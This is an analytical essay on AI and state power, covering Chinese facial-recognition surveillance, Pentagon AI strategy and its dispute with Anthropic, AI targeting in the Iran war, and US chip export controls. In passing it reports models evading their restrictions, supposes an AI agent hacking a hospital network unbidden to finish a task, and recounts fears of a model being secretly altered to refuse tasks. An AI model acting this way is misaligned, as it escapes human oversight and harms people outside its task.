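Political control may sometimes support growth instead of slowing it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that one form of control, police use of facial recognition, has helped Chinese AI companies develop new products. Police forces pay these companies and may give them access to large collections of images. One contract in Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, required a system covering at least 30 million people. A company that trains its software on such data can reuse what it learns in products for shops or banks.

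The study combines three main sets of data. News reports provide 9,267 cases of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. Almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 show what officials bought. Company and software records cover 7,837 facial-recognition companies, of which 1,095 had won at least one contract from police or other security bodies.

To see whether unrest leads to purchases, the study compares each prefecture (a district usually centred on a city) with itself over time:

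purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + other factors

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as Shanghai's wealth, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country. β, which measures how purchases respond to unrest, is about 0.20. This means that when unrest rises by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), purchases rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

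Something else, such as a local economic boom, could cause both unrest and purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore look at unrest that the weather helps to explain. When protests are happening elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one city also protest. The storm itself should not make police buy software, and weather on its own did not predict purchases. With this method the estimate rises to between 0.35 and 0.38. It depends partly on how the data are randomly divided, and the median over 100 random divisions was 0.24, so the main estimate is probably somewhat high.

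Police AI appears to reduce unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of it, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather that favours protest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police have one standard deviation more AI than average, the increase is 0.69, about a quarter less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local government. But the estimate is imprecise, and the basic version narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Police forces also chose how much AI to buy, so places with more of it may differ in unmeasured ways.

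The study then follows companies after their first security contract from a place with recent unrest. Within two years they had produced about 10 more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies gained less if their first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest. The companies with security contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

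These figures measure the number of products rather than their quality. A program sorted the software into government and commercial uses, with a median accuracy of only 72%. Beraja and colleagues call most of the products small inventions. They don't claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation or that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The findings also complicate the idea of a cycle. Singer and Sheehan classify 2017 to early 2020 as a time of growth with little regulation, but in those years the government was also installing AI surveillance across the country, which increased its power over ordinary people. With facial recognition, Beijing could pursue control and growth at the same time.

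Political control probably affects chatbot companies differently from facial-recognition companies, because censorship makes companies remove data and spend money on filters, while surveillance gives them more data. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China's success in AI will depend on whether the benefits of extra data outweigh the damage that censorship and surveillance do to creativity. The facial-recognition study cannot settle this, because its data end before ChatGPT's release.

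So far, content controls have not stopped Chinese models from spreading abroad. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot, built by local developers on Alibaba's Qwen, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some foreign companies have tried to remove the political bias from DeepSeek's models, not always successfully, and others have not tried. As long as customers abroad care more about price and quality than about censorship, Chinese companies will lose few sales because of it, and Beijing will have little economic reason to relax its controls.

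## Military advantage as a goal

The facial-recognition software that Chinese police buy to control protests could also help soldiers pick out an enemy commander in drone footage. Most military uses of AI are more routine, such as summarising intelligence reports or predicting when a truck engine will fail. A country may gain no advantage from any of these uses if its rivals are doing the same.

A country has a military lead when its forces can do something important in war better than a rival's can. AI may contribute to a lead, but so do training, ammunition and allies. A more ambitious idea is that general AI could decide wars even if nobody built it for fighting. A system that did decades of weapons research in a year, or broke into most of an enemy's networks at once, might make the enemy's tanks almost irrelevant. Aschenbrenner raises this possibility in his argument about automated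 AI research.

These aims lead to different policies. An army that only wants better maintenance can buy software from an ally and doesn't need to care much what its rivals use. A government that wants a lead over a rival benefits from slowing that rival as well as from improving its own forces. If it expects general AI to determine who wins wars, it may treat a few months' delay at a civilian laboratory as a military loss.

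### Why intentions are hard to read

Military AI is harder to monitor than tanks, which have no civilian use and can be counted in satellite images. A data centre looks the same from above whether it trains a customer-service chatbot or a program that identifies warships, and its owner can quickly switch from one to the other. Governments therefore have to judge one another's intentions from speeches, institutions and purchases, and military planners tend to prepare for the worst.

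Rival countries can also use the same model for military purposes. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence work, as Reuters reported that November. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company could not enforce them on a model that anyone could download. Days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama too.

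### The Pentagon's strategy and budget

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) treats military AI as a race. New frontier models must reach the troops within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

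The strategy changes incentives as well as rules. The Pentagon's AI office has to rank many projects by speed and impact and report on them every month to Hegseth's deputy. A manager who finds a dangerous flaw and delays a tool from March to June may drop down the ranking. A tool that soldiers refuse to use shouldn't score well on impact, but a rare and disastrous failure would hardly show up in monthly figures.

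For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion from Congress for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed aircraft. That was little more than 1% of its total request of about $1 trillion. The four largest American AI spenders together invest roughly $13 billion every week. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. The American military is therefore a small customer for the frontier models it needs, and it mostly doesn't pay for their development.

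Hegseth's strategy says that the Pentagon will draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. A Chinese planner who reads it has reason to count Microsoft's data centres as part of American military strength, just as American planners often count Alibaba's as part of China's.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which intensified a dispute with Anthropic that had begun the previous autumn. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines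 choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but refused to give a supplier a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to phone in real time for permission to go beyond the limits. He also feared the company might change Claude's behaviour or disable it during a war.

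On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal label followed on 3 March. The Northern District of California (2026) noted that no American company had previously received it.

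The Pentagon had a good argument that elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights, and the California judge agreed that it may choose its own suppliers. Its argument about sabotage was weaker, because Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The sabotage argument was also hard to square with Hegseth's alternative threat, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security, and with Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

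However, Anthropic could in principle train a future version of Claude to refuse certain military tasks, and tests might not reveal this. That possibility mattered more to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, which heard a separate case under another law. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court ruled for the Pentagon in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

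| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the label under military procurement law | The label under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused contract terms |
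| Fear of sabotage | Baseless | Reasonable |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon may keep removing Claude |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

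In this dispute the Pentagon put its authority ahead of speed. Hegseth gave up a model whose abilities he called "exquisite", and his staff had to spend up to 180 days removing it. But this loss was limited, because OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, so other parts of the government were less willing to give up Anthropic's models.

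### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every minute and a half, although many teams worked at once and some had probably prepared their targets long before.

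An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published the results of its investigation. Palantir has denied that there is any evidence of a fault in its software (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

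Nobody has established publicly whether Maven suggested the school as a target or only displayed one that people had already chosen. It is also unclear how long anyone spent checking the target. These details matter because an old database that listed the school as a military building would have misled a human planner too. AI would have contributed to the error if it made the entry look more certain than it was, or if the pace of targeting left no time to check.

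Maven reportedly still ran Claude at the time, because Trump's ban gave the military six months to stop using it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. His answer about Minab is consistent with the finding in California that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model. A supplier may therefore be unable to tell when a customer breaks its terms.

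Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving a strike has only seconds to decide and no independent information. Even so, the Minab strike does not show that AI makes targeting worse overall. Showing that would require comparing errors per strike with those in earlier wars, and the Pentagon has not released the data.

### The June memorandum and the drone command

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". The phrase could mean either a military lead or something closer to general AI that decides wars. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", but also to test, evaluate, validate and verify them. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to produce standard methods for this testing.

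Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they rely on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) takes the memorandum as evidence that the administration has become more careful. His reasons are models that evaded their restrictions, Mythos's hacking ability and the dispute with Anthropic. This seems partly right. Several of the new safeguards protect the military from its suppliers rather than the public from the military. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them, which would benefit almost everyone.

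On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

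Congress must authorise the command. If it doesn't, Hegseth will probably delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The Army, Navy and Air Force may not want to give up money and staff to a new rival, so whether the command is created will also show how much the drone policy depends on Hegseth personally. A separate headquarters would bring promotions for the officers who join it, which could keep drones a priority after he leaves.

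### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers describe war as moving from a mechanised stage to an "informatised" one and then to an "intelligentised" one. Informatised war depends on networks and precision weapons. In intelligentised war, AI would combine sensor data, recommend tactics and direct drone swarms faster than people could. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". At the 2022 Party congress, Xi promised to develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster.

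The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions. Software that recommends decisions might make up for some of this inexperience. But the Party also wants to keep firm control of the PLA, which may help explain why Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

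China's official defence budget for 2025 was about $250 billion, and many outside estimates of its defence spending are higher. The budget includes no public figure for AI. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used 343 contracts to estimate that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of having civilian firms and universities serve military needs, and the military serve civilian ones. Xi made it a national strategy, and in 2017 the Party set up a commission under his leadership to direct it. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that Beijing was partly trying to copy American practice and often struggled to do it. They disputed the suggestion, sometimes made by American officials,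 that the policy had already turned every Chinese technology company into an arm of the PLA.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. About two-thirds of these companies were founded in 2010 or later.

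The PLA buys from young private companies, though the old defence industry remains important. The notices leave out secret contracts, which probably include some of the most advanced weapons. Counting them also gives a small software order the same weight as a large command system. The findings show that some private companies sell to the PLA, but not that it could take whatever it wanted from the rest. The Pentagon also seeks out young technology companies, though American companies can refuse more easily than Chinese ones.

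### Europe rearms with American help

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A program that finds soldiers in drone footage is exempt if only armed forces use it. If the maker also sells it to police to find suspects, the Act applies to the police version.

The EU AI Act exempts military uses mainly because national security is the responsibility of the member states. Legislators also argued that international law was better suited to regulating warfare, although UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced any rules. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that European governments value military speed above safety. Civil-liberties groups worry more about the exemption for "national security", which a government could use to keep domestic surveillance outside the Act.

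Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European governments a stronger reason to spend on defence than any AI strategy had. According to the European Defence Agency, EU countries spent a little over €200 billion on defence in 2021 and €343 billion in 2024, and were heading for €381 billion in 2025. In 2025 the EU also created SAFE, a €150 billion loan programme for weapons. For products bought with these loans, at least 65% of the cost of components must generally come from the EU, Ukraine or a few closely associated countries.

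That condition creates a trade-off between sovereignty and speed, because American weapons are often available sooner. The United States supplied 64% of the major arms that European NATO members imported between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the system that American forces later used in Iran. European companies such as Germany's Helsing make AI for drones and fighter aircraft, but Europe has no frontier model.

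Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, notes that the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not happen the same way in Europe, because each European country buys for its own forces. A company that refused one defence ministry's terms could still sell to the others. Europe's bigger problem is that the US government can restrict what American suppliers sell there, as its June order to Anthropic showed.

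### Does the need for speed work against safety?

Critics of military AI often argue that defence works against safety because it needs speed. Their argument holds only if faster adoption wins wars, safety testing causes much of the delay, officials respond by cutting tests, and soldiers have little reason of their own to want safe systems.

Fast adoption clearly helps in some fighting. In Ukraine, both sides have had to change their drones' software and radio links within weeks as their opponents learned to jam them. It is less clear that being first with a new weapon decides a whole war. Hegseth's team calls its plan for the drone command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army, but Vincent points out that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

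Much of the delay comes from steps other than testing. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified work. Hegseth's list of obstacles also includes data sharing, contracting and hiring, all of which the Pentagon could speed up without reducing testing. His 30-day deadline for new models is harder to reconcile with safety. A month may be enough to check whether a model summarises reports accurately, but it is probably too short to find rare failures under battle conditions.

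Officials cut tests when in a hurry. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, and his AI strategy rewards speed. The June memorandum orders more testing, but agencies need people to carry it out. If the Barrier Removal Board often waives tests of AI systems, that will be good evidence that officials still put speed ahead of testing.

Soldiers have reason to care about safety, because unreliable weapons can kill the people who use them. The argument is weakest where it assumes otherwise. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese experts had many concerns about whether military AI would be trustworthy.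 In the Anthropic dispute, too, Hegseth objected to a company deciding whether Claude was ready to control weapons by itself, but he did not say that it was ready.

But reliability in the military sense is only part of safety. A missile that hits the building on its target list has worked as intended, even if the building is a school. Military tests also do little to protect people from a dangerous model that a laboratory never sells to the armed forces. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI controllable, which could help civilians as well as soldiers. However, civilian developers can use only the results that agencies publish, and the memorandum allows agencies to keep some of their testing methods secret.

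## Chip exports to China: revenue against military advantage

The United States tries to slow China's military progress by restricting its access to AI chips, because American companies design nearly all of the best ones. But every chip China cannot buy is potentially a lost sale. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, earned $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, about 13% of its revenue. American officials therefore often have to choose between protecting chip companies' revenue and slowing China's military progress.

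If US officials cared only about growth, they would let Nvidia sell any chip to China. If they cared only about military advantage, they would ban every chip useful for advanced AI and close each loophole as soon as they found it. If they saw chips mainly as leverage in trade talks, they would loosen the rules when China offered something in return and tighten them when the talks went badly.

The economic case for selling chips to China is weaker when chips are scarce. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, has limited capacity, so if Nvidia sells a chip to Alibaba, Microsoft may have to wait longer for one. An official who cares only about growth might therefore accept an export ban, at least while American customers would buy everything Nvidia could supply.

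### The 2022 controls and their loopholes

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them, which it would refuse by default. It said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies.

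The first version of the rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections on its best chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 officials closed this loophole by dropping the test for connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory. The H20 is therefore poor at training large models but good at running them, because a running model spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

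### Trump allows the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and in July the administration reversed its decision.

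Officials gave different reasons for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks, and Lutnick also linked the sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. These payments do not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military, and a government interested only in growth would have no reason to tax its own exporters.

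On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. The government takes a 25% share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan. Also on 8 December, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China.

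Huang defends these sales on grounds of security as well as revenue. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on America and stops it from developing alternatives. An official who believes this can approve sales without putting revenue ahead of military advantage. The dispute is then partly about how much sooner Chinese companies would build competitive chips if Nvidia did not sell to China, which nobody can be sure of.

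H200 sales in China have brought in little money so far. The administration granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia has said they attracted little interest. These sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Trump did not allow Nvidia to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. He considered allowing sales of a weaker version in the autumn of 2025, but advisers including Secretary of State Marco Rubio talked him out of raising it with Xi Jinping, according to the Wall Street Journal.

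### Treasury overrules Commerce

Chinese companies could still get Blackwell chips from smugglers or rent time on them in data centres abroad. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, became the best-known company accused of diverting chips to China. It says it takes American export law extremely seriously.

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) draws on six unnamed sources to report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, but that Commerce failed to carry it out. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that new controls would start a trade war with China, while Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, all wanted to go ahead. The article also cites a New York Times report that a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, stopped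 an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened.

Much of this account seems to come from Lutnick's opponents, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. However, Bessent confirmed the main point on television on 13 November. He said four agencies, including his own, had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. But, he said, "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

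In the same interview, Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But Trump had already allowed sales of the H200, a better chip. Either Bessent misspoke or senior officials disagreed on what the policy was.

A scandal then ended the delay. On 12 November Huang resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated on 23 November, disputes it. Three days after he resigned, Commerce's export-control office issued a rule on renting chips remotely. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and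 Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for advanced AI.)

The same press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A specialist quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

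The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, which is low compared with the tens of thousands or more that companies use to train frontier models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder for a Chinese customer to stay below the limit by using several sites, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

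Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk of diversion. But the rule protects some business by letting American companies receive chips in those countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports, and by letting Chinese online shops and social media companies keep renting chips for their recommendation systems.

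The rule came out around the time of Trump's trip to the Shenzhen summit. A government concerned mainly with trade talks would probably have waited. However, the rule did not affect the H200. On 20 November, after returning from Asia, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

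### Congress and the defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three measures on chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill within days.

The first measure would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The second measure would require businesses to track their chips to prevent smuggling. The third, the MATCH Act, would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

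Chip restrictions have support in both parties. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the tracking measure 42 to 0, according to Roll Call. Members of Congress can look tough on China while Nvidia bears most of the cost. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against the tracking measure, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines, and the bill's sponsors have since softened it.

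In 2025 Nvidia helped to keep a different measure, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, out of that year's defence bill. The company has had less success this time. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the three measures to the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If the bill passes, Trump will be unable for a year and a half to offer Blackwell chips in trade talks.

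### Beijing turns down chips and withholds metals

After Washington allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, Chinese officials mostly chose to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, although buying the chips would have helped Chinese companies build better models sooner. In July 2025, soon after the H20 decision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted some Chinese leaders, according to the Financial Times.

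That November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic chips. In January 2026, it reported that customs officers had told freight agents the H200 was not permitted. However, the government soon let a few large companies buy some.

This policy has drawbacks. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so some local governments cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used them. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips in 2025 but failed and went back to Nvidia's.

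But Beijing gave up less growth than its import limits suggest. Chinese companies could train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore while Huawei faced less competition at home. The American remote-access rule could end this arrangement. If Beijing keeps the H200 out even when its companies can no longer rent better chips abroad, that will be much stronger evidence that it puts self-reliance ahead of quick growth.

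Beijing also restricts its own exports. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. The following month, a shortage of magnets stopped production at a Ford plant in Chicago.

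The biggest confrontation began that September, when Washington extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later, China announced that even foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if certain rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of their value. Both governments suspended these rules for a year after Trump met Xi on 30 October. Washington had suspended an export control that it had justified on national security grounds in order to keep rare earths flowing.

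The episode makes Lutnick's fear of a trade war easier to understand. Beijing has also denounced the chip measures in this year's defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could use its licences again if Congress passes the measures.

### What the controls achieve

The United States has much more compute than China partly because of the controls and partly because American companies spend far more. Chinese companies' statements about their own plans are more direct evidence of the controls' effect. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast,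 and licences could preserve some of Moonshot's access, but it suggests that the earlier controls left a large loophole.

Epoch AI estimated that smuggling had supplied about a third of China's compute. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

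Critics of the controls argue that they push China to become more efficient and to make its own chips. There is some evidence of greater efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower connections, and its engineers compensated by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can use them on many more chips, so greater efficiency reduces the effect of China's shortage without closing the gap.

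The argument about domestic chips is harder to answer. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, but Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy from Huawei until the controls cut off their access to Nvidia's best products. For now Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, partly because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. The restrictions on machines may therefore matter more in the long run than those on chips, and the MATCH Act could have a larger effect than the Blackwell ban.

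None of this evidence measures military power. The Chinese armed forces can probably run software for maintenance or drone footage on H20s or Huawei chips. A shortage of the best chips would be a serious military problem for China mainly if frontier models turn out to determine who wins wars.

### Which prediction fits best

| Decision | Best explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
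| Controls of October 2022 | Military advantage | A loophole that Nvidia soon used |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Military advantage | It came during a tariff fight, so it may also have been leverage |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Bargaining | The 15% payment a month later |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Growth, with Huang's argument about dependence | The 25% charge |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Military advantage | Months of delay |

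Military advantage best explains the upper limit on sales. Despite their many differences, Joe Biden and Trump both refused to sell China Nvidia's best chips. Below that limit, bargaining explains much of what happened in 2025. It explains the H200 decision less well, because Trump announced it more than a month after his truce with Xi, and Beijing made no obvious concession in return. Growth explains why Washington listened to Nvidia, but it explains the results poorly, since Beijing rejected most of the chips Washington was willing to sell.

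All three predictions assume that someone in charge was choosing between aims. Trump reportedly made a choice three times in 2026, but nothing happened for six months because the department that writes the rules disagreed. Graham Allison argued that officials defend their own department's view, which fits the delay better than any national goal does.

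## How AI safety became a national security goal

American officials restrict chip exports because they worry about what China's armed forces might do with AI. But AI could also cause a disaster that no enemy intended. AI safety, in the narrow sense, means preventing accidents and loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. AI security means keeping people from misusing, stealing or attacking a model.

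It is a security failure when a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, and a safety failure when an AI agent breaks in without being told to because this helps it finish a task. Testing a model's hacking skill can help with both problems, because that skill affects what a criminal can do with the model and what the model can do alone. The remedies differ, however, because checks on customers may keep criminals from using the model but don't help with an agent that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

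### Why security gets the money

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025).

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and not on bias or free speech. That June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyber-attacks and chemical weapons.

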